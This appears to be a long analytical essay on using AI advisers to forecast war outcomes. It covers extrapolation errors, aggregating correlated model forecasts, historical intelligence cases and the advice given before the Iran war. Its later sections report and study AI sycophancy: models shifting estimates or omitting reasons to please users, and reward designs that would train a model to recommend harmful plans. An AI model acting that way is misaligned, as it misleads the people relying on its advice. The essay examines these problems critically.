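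The models' answers often mentioned that the growth might stop. In one forecast of Brazilian inflation, Claude Opus 4.6's answer said that a currency reform could stabilize prices, then continued "But following the trend..." and gave a median about seven million times too high. Telling models that the trend "may or may not continue" somewhat improved their forecasts of house prices, but not of COVID-19 or hyperinflation. Naming the country and the disease fixed the problem for COVID-19, but naming the country and its inflation data made no difference for hyperinflation.

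Strong and weak models differ in many ways besides strength, so the correlations don't prove that strength is the cause. Merrill and colleagues made a closer comparison using two sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1, each before and after the training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In the artificial epidemics, both the larger size and the training made long-range forecasts worse. The training increased the error at least tenfold in 41% of cases for the smaller model and 63% for the larger one.

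### What this means for war

Some quantities in a war, such as the number of refugees or prices in a besieged city, can grow faster and faster and then stop. If a leader asks about these mid-war, a stronger model may extend the trend much too far. Yearly data on battle deaths give little support for extending a trend, because after any given year the fighting was about as likely to escalate as to calm down. The staff should ask for percentiles, score them with the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), and not assume that the newest model has the best upper estimates.

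The result doesn't show that AI advisers exaggerate how bad a war will be. Before the first strike there are no casualty figures to extrapolate, and the five models asked about Iran underestimated how bad the war would be. None of the game questions concerned who would win a war. The test also stops at the 90th percentile, so it doesn't measure how well models predict the 1-in-100 disasters that can account for most of the expected deaths. *CivWorldBench* (2026), another test built on Freeciv, warns that good performance in the game does not validate policy recommendations for human societies. Bad performance in the game likewise doesn't show that a model's advice about a real war would be bad.

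Newer models have also appeared since. Merrill and colleagues mostly kept the models' reasoning to a minimum outside the game, but in the game the reversal was at least as strong among models that reasoned normally. Nobody seems to have run an equivalent test on wars, and it would be hard to find enough cases.

### The aluminum tubes

An adviser can also go wrong by considering too few explanations. In 2002, American intelligence agencies mistook Iraq's aluminum rocket tubes for parts of centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. Specialists at the Energy Department and the State Department's intelligence bureau disputed this at the time, and the tubes had the same dimensions as those in an artillery rocket that Iraq already made.

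The table uses invented numbers to illustrate how focusing on centrifuges could mislead an analyst. The evidence is that Iraq secretly bought strong tubes made to precise specifications. The third column gives the chance of seeing that evidence if a given explanation is true.

| Explanation | Starting probability | Chance of the evidence | Product | Updated probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centrifuges | 50% | 80% | 0.40 | 67% |
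| Rockets | 30% | 60% | 0.18 | 30% |
| Something else | 20% | 10% | 0.02 | 3% |

Dividing each product by their total, 0.60, gives the updated probabilities. Suppose the analyst never thinks of rockets and gives the whole remaining 50% to "something else", which would rarely produce such evidence. The products are then 0.40 and 0.05, and the probability of centrifuges rises to 89%. The same evidence looks much more incriminating because the analyst has left out the other explanation that fits it. The analyst also has no reason to compare the tubes with Iraq's rockets, which would have been the most useful check.

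Some American experts had thought of rockets, the right explanation, but it got too little weight. Asking about several possibilities at once, as Friedman recommends, makes that mistake less likely, especially if the adviser has to explain how well the evidence fits each one. It doesn't help when nobody has thought of the right explanation.

### Leaving room for something else

Before the Iran war, few people would have listed the possibility that American forces would prepare to intercept a Chinese ship because a chatbot had misidentified its cargo. An adviser cannot give a probability to an event it hasn't imagined, but it can reserve some probability for "something else". Claude's memo on Iran reserved none because its four scenarios were supposed to cover everything.

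If the adviser reserves 15% for "something else", it multiplies every other probability by 0.85. Three outcomes with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20% then become 42.5%, 25.5% and 17%.

Past surprises can help set the size of the reserve. Suppose the staff find 20 earlier crises for which officials listed the possible outcomes in advance, and in three of them the actual outcome was not on the list. The rate of surprise is 3 in 20, or 15%. With so few cases, it is safer to add one surprise and one non-surprise to the count, a correction that goes back to Pierre-Simon Laplace. That gives 4 in 22, or 18%. The correction also prevents the staff from reserving nothing when they find no surprises. With none in 10 crises, the estimate is 1 in 12, or about 8%.

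Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed a different method, which estimates the chance that the next case will be of a new kind. It uses the kinds seen only once, because they indicate how often new kinds are still appearing. Suppose the staff identify the biggest surprise in each of 40 past wars, and six kinds of surprise appear exactly once. The estimated chance that the next war's biggest surprise will be of a new kind is 6 in 40, or 15%.

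Both estimates depend on how the staff sort the cases. A vague outcome such as "the war goes badly" covers almost anything and makes surprises look rare, while a very detailed list makes almost every war a surprise. The lists must have been written before the crises, because once people know the outcome, they tend to think they had anticipated it.

These methods fail in a truly new situation, because they assume that the next crisis will resemble earlier ones. In July 1945, no record of past wars could have shown how a government would respond to an atomic bomb. A reserve of 15% taken from other wars would have been falsely precise, because nobody could have had good reason to prefer it to 5% or 50%. The reserve also doesn't show whether the surprise will be good or bad, or how to prepare for it. At most, it is a reason to hold back some troops and fuel, and to prefer steps that the president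 can reverse.

### A number, a range or a sturdier plan

Some analysts call uncertainty "deep" when people don't know the probabilities or can't agree on how the situation works. These analysts disagree about what an adviser should then give a leader.

One view is that the adviser should still give a single number. A president who will attack only if the chance of success is at least 60% has to treat the chance as either above or below 60%, however little anyone knows. If the adviser gives no number, the president makes that judgment privately, and nobody can question it or check it later. A number can also include the other doubts, as the 70% for the blockaded port includes the chance that the analysis is wrong. People can make useful numerical forecasts about war and politics, as the Canadian analysts did, though those analysts mostly chose questions on which they had some evidence.

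The best argument for a range is that the same number can rest on very different evidence. A 70% estimate might come from a hundred similar cases or from a guess, and the guess could easily become 40% next week. By giving a range of 40% to 80%, the adviser warns the president that the estimate could move. If the president needs at least 30% to go ahead, the whole range is high enough, and more information is unlikely to change the decision. If the president needs 60%, it may be worth waiting for more information.

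However, ranges have serious problems. "Between 10% and 90%" is almost impossible to prove wrong, and an eager president can pick the upper end. The adviser also has to explain what the range means. It could be the spread of expert opinion or how far the estimate might move after a month of spying, and those can be very different. Verbal confidence levels such as "low confidence" can cause the same confusion.

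A third approach is to spend less effort on the probabilities and more on the plan. Researchers at RAND, an American policy research organization, developed a method for this called robust decision making. Analysts start with a few plans and use a computer to test each against hundreds or thousands of combinations of assumptions. They look for what the failures have in common, change the plans to deal with it, and test them again. They want a plan that works acceptably in many futures, even if another plan would do better in the most likely one.

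Suppose the president is choosing between two plans, and the staff have scored how good each result would be. The scores are invented.

| Plan | Neighbor gives in quickly | War drags on | Third country joins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full attack | 100 | −60 | −200 |
| Limited strikes, then a pause | 50 | 10 | −40 |

If the probabilities of the three futures are 70%, 20% and 10%, the full attack is worth 38 points on average and the limited strikes 33. If they are 60%, 25% and 15%, the full attack is worth only 15 and the limited strikes 26.5. No adviser can reliably tell those two sets of probabilities apart. But choosing the limited strikes would leave the president at most 50 points worse off than the other plan, while choosing the full attack could leave the president as much as 160 points worse off. That is a good reason to prefer the limited strikes without settling the probabilities.

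Critics can fairly reply that the method still relies on probabilities when analysts choose which futures to include. Almost any plan fails in a strange enough disaster, so analysts have to decide which disasters are likely enough to count. The method also can't test a plan against a future that nobody has imagined. RAND has applied it largely to long-term problems such as water supply, where planners can adjust over decades and face no opponent. In a war, the enemy will look for weaknesses in whatever plan the president chooses.

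The case for numbers is the strongest of the three, because without them nobody can check later how good the adviser was. The adviser should give a probability for every claim that events can prove true or false, state the main assumption behind it, and say what the probability would be if that assumption were false. The staff should then change the probabilities by about ten percentage points and see whether the preferred plan changes. If it does, as in this case, the president should choose the plan that would do less harm if the forecast is wrong.

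## Combining forecasts without hiding disagreement

A president's staff can put the same question to an AI adviser many times, or to several different systems, and must then summarize the resulting probabilities for the leader. The average is usually more accurate than a typical single answer, but averaging helps much less when the answers come from similar models. The average also leaves out why the answers differ, which may be the most useful thing the staff have learned.

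### Why averages do well

Suppose three advisers put the chance that the neighbor's government accepts the president's terms at 60%, 70% and 80%, and it does accept. Their squared errors are 0.16, 0.09 and 0.04, or about 0.097 on average. Their average forecast, 70%, has a squared error of 0.09, which is slightly better. Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, explain this with an identity that holds for any set of forecasts:

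squared error of the average = average squared error − average squared distance from the average

In the example, that is 0.0967 − 0.0067 = 0.09. The subtracted term is never negative, so the average forecast never scores worse than the individual forecasts do on average. Averaging improves the score more when the forecasts differ more, and not at all when they are identical. The average forecast can still score worse than the best individual forecast, which here was the adviser's 80%.

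Over many questions, the gain depends on whether the forecasters make the same mistakes. If each forecaster's errors have a variance of σ², and any two forecasters' errors have a correlation of ρ, then the variance of the average error of *k* forecasters is

σ² × (1 + (*k* − 1)ρ) / *k*

If forecasters' errors are independent (ρ = 0), averaging ten forecasts cuts the error variance to a tenth of a single forecast's, because one adviser's excess optimism tends to cancel another's excess pessimism. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging ten forecasts cuts the variance only to 55%, and adding more forecasters cannot bring it below 50%.

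### Mean, median and log-odds

Staff can combine probabilities by taking the mean, taking the median (the middle forecast), or averaging log-odds. The log-odds of a probability *p* are ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), so forecasts of 60%, 70% and 80% become 0.405, 0.847 and 1.386. Their average is 0.880, which converts back to about 71%.

| Forecasts | Mean | Median | Average log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60%, 70%, 80% | 70% | 70% | 71% |
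| 70%, 70%, 99% | 80% | 70% | 89% |
| 70%, 70%, 99.9% | 80% | 70% | 95% |

The methods give nearly the same result when the forecasts are close together, but very different results when one adviser is nearly certain. An adviser who moves from 99% to 99.9% is claiming to be wrong once in a thousand times instead of once in a hundred. Averaging log-odds gives that change a lot of weight, while the median does not change. The extra weight helps if the adviser has earned such confidence, but the officials in Friedman's survey were wrong more than a quarter of the time when they claimed to be certain. A forecast of exactly 100% has infinite log-odds and would override all the others, so researchers usually trim it to about 99.9% first.

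For language models, the method of combining forecasts seems to matter less than which forecasts are included. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) reports that averaging log-odds over repeated runs did not consistently beat the plain mean. The median is a sensible default when a staff doesn't know which advisers tend to exaggerate.

### When the average is too timid

A combined forecast should sometimes be more extreme than any of the individual forecasts. Suppose two analysts both start with a 50% chance that a neighboring country will attack. One then sees satellite photographs of fuel convoys, and the other sees intercepted orders canceling soldiers' leave. Each clue is three times as likely if an attack is coming as if it isn't, so each analyst arrives at 75%. The average of their forecasts is also 75%, but if the two clues are independent, someone who knew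 both would multiply the odds by three twice and get 9 to 1, or 90%.

Forecasters correct for this by extremizing, or pushing the combined forecast further from 50%. They usually multiply the average log-odds by a constant. In the earlier example, multiplying 0.880 by 1.5 gives 1.319, which raises the combined forecast from 71% to about 79%. Mandel and Barnes used the same formula, with a constant of 2.2, to correct the Canadian analysts' underconfidence.

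*Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* (2014) argues for moving a combined forecast away from 50%, partly because each forecaster allows for their own ignorance but not for what the others know. The other reason is that probabilities stop at 0% and 100%. Someone whose best judgment would be 97% can err downward by a long way but upward by only three points, so random errors pull the mean, but not the median, toward 50%.

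If both analysts had looked at the same photographs, the right combined forecast would have been 75%. The same applies to ten runs of one language model given the same news. If all ten answer 75%, multiplying the log-odds by 1.5 would raise the forecast to 84% without any new information. When the two analysts' information partly overlaps, the right multiplier is between 1 (the same evidence) and 2 (separate evidence).

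Extremizing can move a forecast in the wrong direction. Suppose the probability of the attack had started at 10% instead of 50%. Each clue alone then raises it to 25%, and the two together raise it to 50%. But the usual formula lowers a 25% forecast because it is below 50%, and a constant of 2 returns it to 10%. *Skew-Adjusted Extremized-Mean* notes that the adjustment should, more precisely, move a forecast away from the prior probability, the probability before anyone saw the evidence. This matters for war forecasts because many of the worst outcomes have low base rates.

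The constant is also easy to abuse. *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts* points out that it is one more number that forecasters can choose freely, and a staff can always find a value that would have worked on past questions. A president's staff will rarely have enough past wars to estimate it. They should leave the average unadjusted unless they can name the separate evidence behind each forecast.

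### Where these methods proved themselves

These techniques owe much of their reputation to the Good Judgment Project. Philip Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers led the project, which won a forecasting tournament that the US government launched in 2010. Martin (2026), in *Improving Geopolitical Forecasts with Bayesian Networks*, attributes its success to training, teams and statistical aggregation, and says it beat professional intelligence analysts who could read classified information. One of his sources for that comparison is Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the project.

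In earlier work that Martin summarizes, training in probabilistic reasoning and working in a team both predicted accuracy, but the most important predictors were how long people thought about a question and how often they updated their forecasts. Team members who share what they know have overlapping information, so staff should extremize a team's average forecast less than the average forecast of strangers.

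A typical method built on the project's work keeps the most recent 72% of forecasts on a question. It gives more weight to people who have been accurate before and who update often, with the lowest scorers on each measure getting a tenth of the weight of the highest. It then multiplies the log-odds of the weighted average by 1.5, which extremizes the forecast, or moves it away from 50%. Some extremizing made sense because the volunteers were mostly ordinary people working from whatever they happened to read. Satopää et al. (2014) cite evidence that extremizing improved average forecasts of international events.

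Martin tested whether a more elaborate method, a Bayesian network, could do better, using 694,442 forecasts by 9,480 people on 303 of the project's questions. A Bayesian network is a diagram of variables joined by arrows, with a table of probabilities showing how each variable depends on those pointing to it. It could in principle learn that a forecast far from the consensus is usually a mistake, but deserves attention when it comes from someone with an excellent record.

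The simple recipe performed best, with an AUC of 0.985, compared with 0.940 for the best network and about 0.84 for the best logistic regression, a standard statistical model. AUC is the chance that a method gives a higher probability to a randomly chosen event that happened than to one that did not, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Networks that learned how the variables depend on each other did no better than networks that treated the variables as unrelated.

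The comparison slightly disadvantaged the networks. They received each person's forecast and its distance from the combined forecast, but not whether it was above or below. They also had to sort every number into a few bins, which discarded much of the information. Extremizing the combined forecasts by multiplying their log-odds by 1.5 doesn't change the AUC, because AUC measures only discrimination. The result therefore supports weighted averaging but doesn't show that extremizing helped.

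### Fifty opinions from one source

Several language models provide much less independent information than the same number of people. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) put 568 resolved forecasting questions to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with the 0.1 to 0.3 that Spiro cites as typical for people. By the formula for the variance of an average, three models with that correlation are equivalent to about 1.2 independent models (Spiro's figure is 1.3), while three people with a correlation of 0.2 would be equivalent to about 2.1 independent people.

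These are old models, but they answered questions in 2025 about events going back to 2019, so some models' training data probably included the outcomes. Removing 154 suspicious questions left the correlation almost unchanged, at 0.78. A bigger problem is that Spiro measured error as the forecast minus the outcome. If two advisers independently give a coup a 30% chance and it happens, both are off by 70 points, however differently they reasoned. The correlation therefore overstates how similarly the models reason.

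*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) separates two kinds of error in a different task, making rough estimates of unfamiliar quantities. Repeated runs of one model scattered independently around its typical answer, so averaging them removed the scatter. But the typical answers of different models tended to be wrong on the same items and in the same direction, with a correlation of about 0.65 after limiting the influence of a few enormous errors. On one set of questions, pooling 15 models did not reduce their bias at all, though it would have reduced it almost fourfold if their biases had been independent. Averaging fifty runs of one AI adviser will therefore estimate its typical answer quite precisely, even if that answer is wrong.

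Studies of quite different tasks have found similar results. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5% and at least one model was right on 98.4%. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. The problem also affects other kinds of models. *Not All Accuracy Is Equal* (2025) calculates that combining COVID-19 forecasting models improved accuracy by 34%, whereas combining unbiased models with independent errors would have improved it by 97%.

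Buying models from several companies may not help much. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same developer made more similar errors, which would favor using several developers, but that more accurate models also made more similar errors. The study of small models found no clear difference between models from the same family and others. Systems may also share hidden sources. If several take their forecasts from the same prediction market, as Good Judgment suspects, their agreement adds no evidence beyond that market's price.

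### A few good and different forecasters

Most of the gain from combining models comes from a few forecasters that are accurate and make different mistakes. Aitchison and colleagues, who work at the forecasting company Mantic, gave five models the same research on 113 questions from a Metaculus tournament. They then tried all 101 permitted ways of dividing five forecasts among the models. The best combination used two forecasts from a model trained for forecasting and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4.

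Grok 4 ranked only third on its own, but removing it lowered the team's score the most, by about 1.7 points on a scale where answering 50% earns 0 and perfect foresight earns 100. Removing GPT-5 or Gemini lowered the score by less than 0.1 points, because each could substitute for the other. The researchers chose the best team on the same questions they used to score it and calculated no margins of error, so the ranking is more reliable than the sizes of the gaps.

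*Two Heads Are Better Than One* (Peng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested whether two weaker models can match a stronger one. The researchers compared 70 forecasters in 16 groups on ForecastBench questions. They used half of the data to learn how much weight to give each member of a pair and the other half to test the result. In 11 of the 16 groups, at least one pair of weaker models did as well as the group's strongest model.

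That finding is weaker than it sounds because it counts only the best pair in each group, chosen after the results were known. Of all 1,121 pairs, 28% matched the strongest model when combined with learned weights, and only 6% did when simply averaged. Learning the weights requires a long record on similar questions, which a staff won't have for wars. Adding a third, fourth or fifth model brought no consistent improvement.

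Adding many weak forecasters makes a combined forecast worse. In Metaculus's summer 2026 tournament, the ten best bots together almost tied with the professionals, at −0.26, while all 274 together scored −12.08. Wilson found that teams of 30 or more also did worse than the top ten. The spring results were similar. The best bot alone scored −4.51, teams of two to ten scored about −2, and larger teams did worse, with the decline leveling off at around 50 bots. Metaculus picked the spring teams by their results on other questions, so hindsight doesn't explain the pattern. Because Metaculus used the median forecast, enough poor bots could pull it away from the good bots' forecasts.

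*The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) reports a tournament on predicting the success of new ventures in which the best model beat the average of 20 models. But people knew which model was best only once the results were in. A staff facing a new war has to guess which model will be best, and combining forecasts from three to ten systems with good records protects it from a bad guess.

### Five at 90% and five at 20%

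Suppose the staff run ten analyses of whether the neighbor's government will accept the president's terms after an attack. Five give a probability of 90% and five give 20%. The mean and median are both 55%, and averaging the log-odds gives 60%, but none of the ten analyses produced an estimate close to either number.

Each of the ten advisers thinks the answer is fairly clear, but a president who hears "55%" will probably imagine that they all think the matter is close to a coin toss. When the staff read the reasoning, they find that the optimistic analyses assume the neighbor's generals will desert the government after the first strikes, and the pessimistic ones assume the generals will stay loyal.

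The 55% is then a weighted average of the kind used earlier for model error, with a weight of one half on each assumption. That weight comes from how many runs happened to make each assumption, which is not evidence about the generals. If eight runs had assumed desertion and two loyalty, the mean would have been 76%.

The staff should instead ask how likely the generals are to desert. If the best answer is 20%, the combined forecast is

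0.2 × 0.90 + 0.8 × 0.20 = 0.34

So once someone has asked about the assumption directly, the same ten analyses support a forecast of 34% rather than 55%. The new forecast is only as reliable as the 20% estimate, but spies and historians can at least investigate that estimate.

An AI system can help find the assumption behind a disagreement. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes a system in which several agents research a question separately. Its developers first asked a language model to read all the forecasts, weigh their merits and produce a final number, but this did no better than taking the mean. They then had a supervising agent search the other agents' reasoning for disagreements. Staff could use a list of these even if they combined the forecasts themselves. But the supervisor will probably miss any assumption that all the agents share.

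### The house in Abbottabad

In the spring of 2011, President Barack Obama had to decide whether to send troops to a house in Abbottabad, Pakistan, where Osama bin Laden might be living. *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2014) describes a meeting that March, drawing on the journalist Mark Bowden. The leader of the CIA team put the chance as high as 95%. Michael Morell, the agency's deputy director, put it at 60%. Most people seemed to put it at about 80%, and some put it as low as 40% or even 30%.

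Obama complained that he was getting "not more certainty but more confusion". Friedman and Zeckhauser write that he concluded the odds were about 50-50. *The Point Of Probabilities*, on the economist John Kay's website, disputes that reading of what Obama said. A week after the raid, in an interview that WUSF (2014) rebroadcast, Obama called it "a 55-45 situation".

Friedman and Zeckhauser argue that the numbers were less confusing than they seemed. They imagine two urns, one with a 40% chance of yielding a red marble and the other with an 80% chance. Someone who draws from one without knowing which is which has a 60% chance of getting red. Similarly, a leader who finds estimates of 40% and 80% equally believable should act as if the chance were 60%. A range of probabilities always implies a single number, even if nobody states it.

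By that logic, 50-50 was probably too low. The five figures in Bowden's account average 61%, and the average for everyone in the room would have been higher, since most were reportedly near 80%. Friedman and Zeckhauser note that people tend to give more cautious estimates when they are unsure of the probabilities themselves. Bin Laden was in the house, but we can't tell from that one outcome whether 60%, 80% or 95% was the best estimate. Extremizing the average, by moving it closer to 100%, would have been hard to justify, because the analysts were presumably working from much the same circumstantial evidence.

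A single number would have helped Obama decide that night, but he could not have judged from it whether to wait. Friedman and Zeckhauser therefore recommend giving a leader one probability and a statement of how far new information might move it, and they advise against presenting a range of estimates. They have a point, since a list of estimates running from 30% to 95% confused Obama.

But the spread is a poor guide to how far an estimate might move unless the staff know what caused it. The analysts at 40% may have known something the team leader did not, in which case an hour of comparing notes might have brought everyone closer together. If they had read the same file and trusted it less, more discussion would not have changed their estimates. Or they may have thought a drug dealer or a rich recluse might live in such a house, a possibility someone could have tried to check.

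So the staff should tell the leader how widely the analyses differ and why. In the invented case, they would tell the president that the chance of acceptance is about 34%, that the analyses range from 20% to 90%, and that the difference depends on whether the generals desert. They would also say whether anyone could find out more about the generals before the president has to decide. If the staff can't find the cause of a disagreement, they should say so rather than keep rerunning the model in the hope that the disagreement disappears.

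## Why advisers please leaders, and how far AI estimates bend

The staff may combine their analyses well and arrive at an honest estimate of 34%, but someone still has to take it to a president who hoped for 70%. If the president promotes people for agreeing, they will probably raise the estimate before presenting it. Robert Axelrod and Scott Page, who study game theory at the University of Michigan, argue that advisers can support plans they expect to do harm even when the leader rewards good advice and punishes bad advice equally. They describe this in the abstract of their 2026 PNAS paper, reprinted by The Living Library.

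### How a bad plan can suit an adviser

Suppose a plan has a 90% chance of a gain worth 1 and a 10% chance of a loss worth 20. The median result is a gain of 1, but the average is

0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−20) = −1.1

so the country should turn the plan down. Now suppose the president gives an adviser who backed the plan one unit of reward if it works and one unit of punishment if it fails. On average the adviser gains 0.9 − 0.1, or 0.8, by backing it. The punishment would have to be more than nine times the reward before the adviser did better by staying silent.

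Axelrod and Page call such an adviser a rational sycophant. The incentive to please the leader arises when a plan's median result is good but its average result is bad, and the danger is greatest when a small but meaningful share of results are catastrophic. War fits that description well, because a few enormous wars account for so many of the deaths.

Experience does little to help a president spot a rational sycophant. If the president tries five plans like this one, each with a 90% chance of working, there is a 59% chance (0.9^5) that all five work. The adviser who backed them then has a perfect record, and a colleague who opposed them seems to have been wrong every time. The president will probably listen to the first adviser on the sixth plan.

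An adviser who is enthusiastic about a military action can mislead a leader without lying. The forecast "This has a 90% chance of success" may be perfectly calibrated, but it leaves out how much would be lost if the action failed. A president can find this out by asking how bad the other 10% would be.

In the Ford School of Public Policy's *Behind every overconfident leader might be a 'rational sycophant'* (2026), Axelrod and Page recommend that leaders judge advisers by the depth and coherence of their advice instead of by results, and adopt formal procedures that cover the worst case. They admit that leaders can hardly avoid rewarding advice that turns out well. Judging an AI adviser by depth and coherence would also work poorly, since a language model can write a detailed, coherent case for almost anything.

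Their mathematical model shows that advisers can benefit from backing a harmful plan, but it doesn't measure how often they back one for that reason. They suggest that such incentives may partly explain the Vietnam War, the Challenger space shuttle disaster and General Motors' decision to keep a faulty ignition switch.

Axelrod also applies the idea to two current wars. He told the Ford School of Public Policy that the presidents of Russia and the United States reward advisers who agree with them and punish those who don't. He thinks this likely contributed to their "unwarranted optimism" about the first results of attacking Ukraine and Iran. But a leader who rewards agreement gets ordinary flattery, which doesn't depend on advisers calculating results or on the risk of a rare catastrophe. Even if Axelrod is right about both presidents, their examples would not confirm the new part of the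 theory.

### What Trump heard before the Iran war

Reporters have reconstructed much of the advice Donald Trump received about Iran, and it included plenty of bad news. On February 11, 2026, Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu spent an hour in the White House Situation Room arguing for a joint war. According to The Irish Times, Trump replied, "Sounds good to me." Overnight, American analysts divided the Israeli case into four parts. They judged that the United States could kill Iran's supreme leader and cripple the country's ability to threaten its neighbors. They considered the other two, a popular uprising and a new secular government, detached from reality.

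Other warnings covered what Iran would do next:

- General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that a major campaign would drastically deplete American weapons stocks and that the Strait of Hormuz would be very hard to secure. Trump assumed that Iran would give in before it closed the strait.
- Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, told Trump days before the attack that killing the supreme leader could produce an even harder-line government. She also said Iran would likely move to close the strait and strike American forces and allies, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarized by Ynetnews.
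- The National Intelligence Council, which writes assessments for all the US intelligence agencies, expected Iran to follow procedures for preserving continuity of power if Khamenei died. The Washington Post described its classified report, as The Daily Beast's *Trump Ignored Grim Warnings Before Starting His War* recounts.

Trump also heard encouraging things. A US official told Reuters that the briefings combined blunt assessments of possible American casualties with the prospect of a generational shift in the region, according to Ynetnews' *officials warned Trump that Iran strike is 'high risk, high reward'*. In the Journal's account, Trump suggested several times that the military could deal with complications as they arose, and Caine and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth answered that they would manage.

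The way advisers gave the warnings also weakened them. Caine insisted that his job was to present options and risks, not to tell the president what to do, and some listeners thought he was arguing every side at once. He might describe how difficult one part of the operation would be and then mention that the United States had an almost unlimited supply of cheap precision bombs. The Irish Times reports that Caine saw these as separate observations, but Trump appeared to think the second canceled the first. Trump seems to have taken an operational fact, the supply of bombs, as the answer to a strategic question.

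At the final meeting on February 26, Vice President JD Vance told Trump that the war was a bad idea but that he would support it. The communications director said that whatever Trump decided would be right. CIA Director John Ratcliffe, who had called Netanyahu's regime-change scenarios "farcical" two weeks earlier, now told the president that whether regime change was possible depended on the definition: "If we just mean killing the supreme leader, we can probably do that." This answer was more welcome because it addressed an easier question, though it did not contradict his earlier one. An AI adviser could also please a leader by answering an easier question, even if all its probabilities were accurate.

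Axelrod's suggestion therefore fits the advisers' deference better than it fits their forecasts. Most of them seem to have described the risks honestly and then declined to say that the risks were a reason not to attack. Their deference may not have mattered much by then, because Trump had effectively made up his mind weeks before, according to several advisers. He also had his own recent experience to weigh against the war games and intelligence reports. When the commentator Tucker Carlson asked how he knew the war would be okay, Trump said, "Because it always is." Iran had responded weakly to American strikes in June 2025, and no Americans had died in the January raid that captured Venezuela's president. RUSI's *Missing Intelligence* argues that the raid inflated Trump's expectations of what could happen in Iran.

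The administration gives a different account, although it has said little about the meetings themselves. The White House declined to comment on the account in The Irish Times, which originally appeared in The New York Times. In August a spokeswoman said that Trump had devastated Iran's military and nuclear infrastructure and would never let Iran have a nuclear weapon. Hilotin's *Trump questions Hegseth, Caine after 'rosy' Iran war forecasts* summarizes a report in The Atlantic that people close to Trump later accused Hegseth of giving him an overly optimistic picture. The Pentagon rejected this and said that Hegseth provides the "full operational picture". The White House said Trump had full confidence in both Hegseth and Caine.

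Nearly all of these accounts rely on unnamed officials who spoke after the war had started. By then, officials had reason to say they had warned against it, and Trump's friends had reason to blame Hegseth. The National Intelligence Council's report is better evidence because the council wrote it before the attack, though the public knows about it only through three anonymous sources.

### How a model learns to agree

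Training can teach an AI adviser to please leaders, even though it has no career to protect. Developers commonly show people pairs of a model's answers and ask which is better. They train a second program, called a preference model, to predict these choices, then train the language model to give answers that the preference model scores highly. If people tend to prefer answers that agree with them, this process rewards agreement, even though the developers didn't intend it to.

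Training can turn raters' slight preference for agreement into a strong habit in the model. In a standard version of this training, a constant β controls how closely the model has to stay to its earlier behavior. If one answer scores *r* points more than another, ideal training would multiply the odds of choosing it by e^(*r*/β). If raters pick the agreeing answer 55% of the time, it scores about 0.2 points higher, which is the log-odds of 55%. With a β of 0.1, a model that used to agree half the time would end up agreeing at odds of about 7.4 to 1, or 88% of the time. These numbers are invented, and real training only approximates the ideal.

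*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) summarizes a long line of research that supports this explanation, in which both people and preference models gave higher ratings to answers that affirmed the user. Mrinank Sharma and colleagues did some of the early work. Their 2024 study, as described in *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026), distinguished between a model that changes its answer to match a user's belief, one that changes its feedback to suit the user, and one that repeats the user's errors.

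The best-known failure came in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because the model had become too sycophantic. The company said it had put too much weight on short-term user feedback, according to TechTarget.

Sycophancy has persisted since then. TechTarget reports that Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested 11 leading models in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* and found that the models affirmed users' conduct 49% more often than people did. Ye and colleagues surveyed 106 experts, and 94% agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem in current systems.

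However, Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, found that leading models are measurably sycophantic but not becoming more so. The study's 1,500 participants did not prefer more sycophantic advice, and on average the advice moved them away from their initial leanings. Cheng and colleagues' participants, by contrast, rated sycophantic answers more highly. Their study concerned personal conduct and conflicts, while Schwardmann's covered 30 kinds of decision from economics and the social sciences. We don't know which study's participants a president asking about a war would resemble.

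Rankings of models also depend on what the tester counts as sycophancy. Ye and colleagues note that one test ranked Google's Gemini the most sycophantic model and another ranked it the least. The first measured whether models gave up correct answers when users objected, and the second measured behaviors such as emotional validation. For a war forecast, a president's staff should care mostly about whether the model changes its estimates and which reasons it leaves out. Researchers have studied omissions less. Of the 70 papers that Ye and colleagues reviewed, 44 covered models that openly endorsed a user's factual error, and only 11 covered models that let the error pass without comment. Schwardmann's model bent its advice mostly in a less open way, by offering more of the considerations that favored the user's initial view.

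### Would rewarding results help?

A developer might try to avoid the problem by rewarding a model for how its recommendations turn out rather than how much people like them. Whether this works depends on what the reward measures. Axelrod and Page wrote about human advisers, so extending their argument to such a model is an inference, but the arithmetic is the same. The table uses the plan with a 90% chance of gaining 1 and a 10% chance of losing 20, and assumes that the model receives zero reward if it advises against the plan.

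| Reward for recommending the plan | Average reward | What training encourages |
|---|---|---|
| +1 if it works, −1 if it fails | +0.8 | Recommending it |
| The actual gain or loss | −1.1 | Opposing it |
| The actual gain or loss, but never below −5 | +0.4 | Recommending it |

The last row matters because engineers often cap extreme rewards to keep training stable. Even without a cap, the training examples may not include a catastrophe. If a kind of plan has a 99% chance of gaining 1 and a 1% chance of losing 200, its average result is about −1. But there is a 61% chance that 50 training examples would include no catastrophe, and the model would then learn that such plans always work.

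Rewarding the model's probabilities with a proper scoring rule, such as the Brier score, removes its reason to exaggerate the 90%. But the 90% doesn't measure how bad a failure could be, so the model would also have to forecast that.

Users of most chatbots rate an answer when they read it. If the question is about a war, it could be years before anyone knows whether the answer was right.

### The same question with three different opinions

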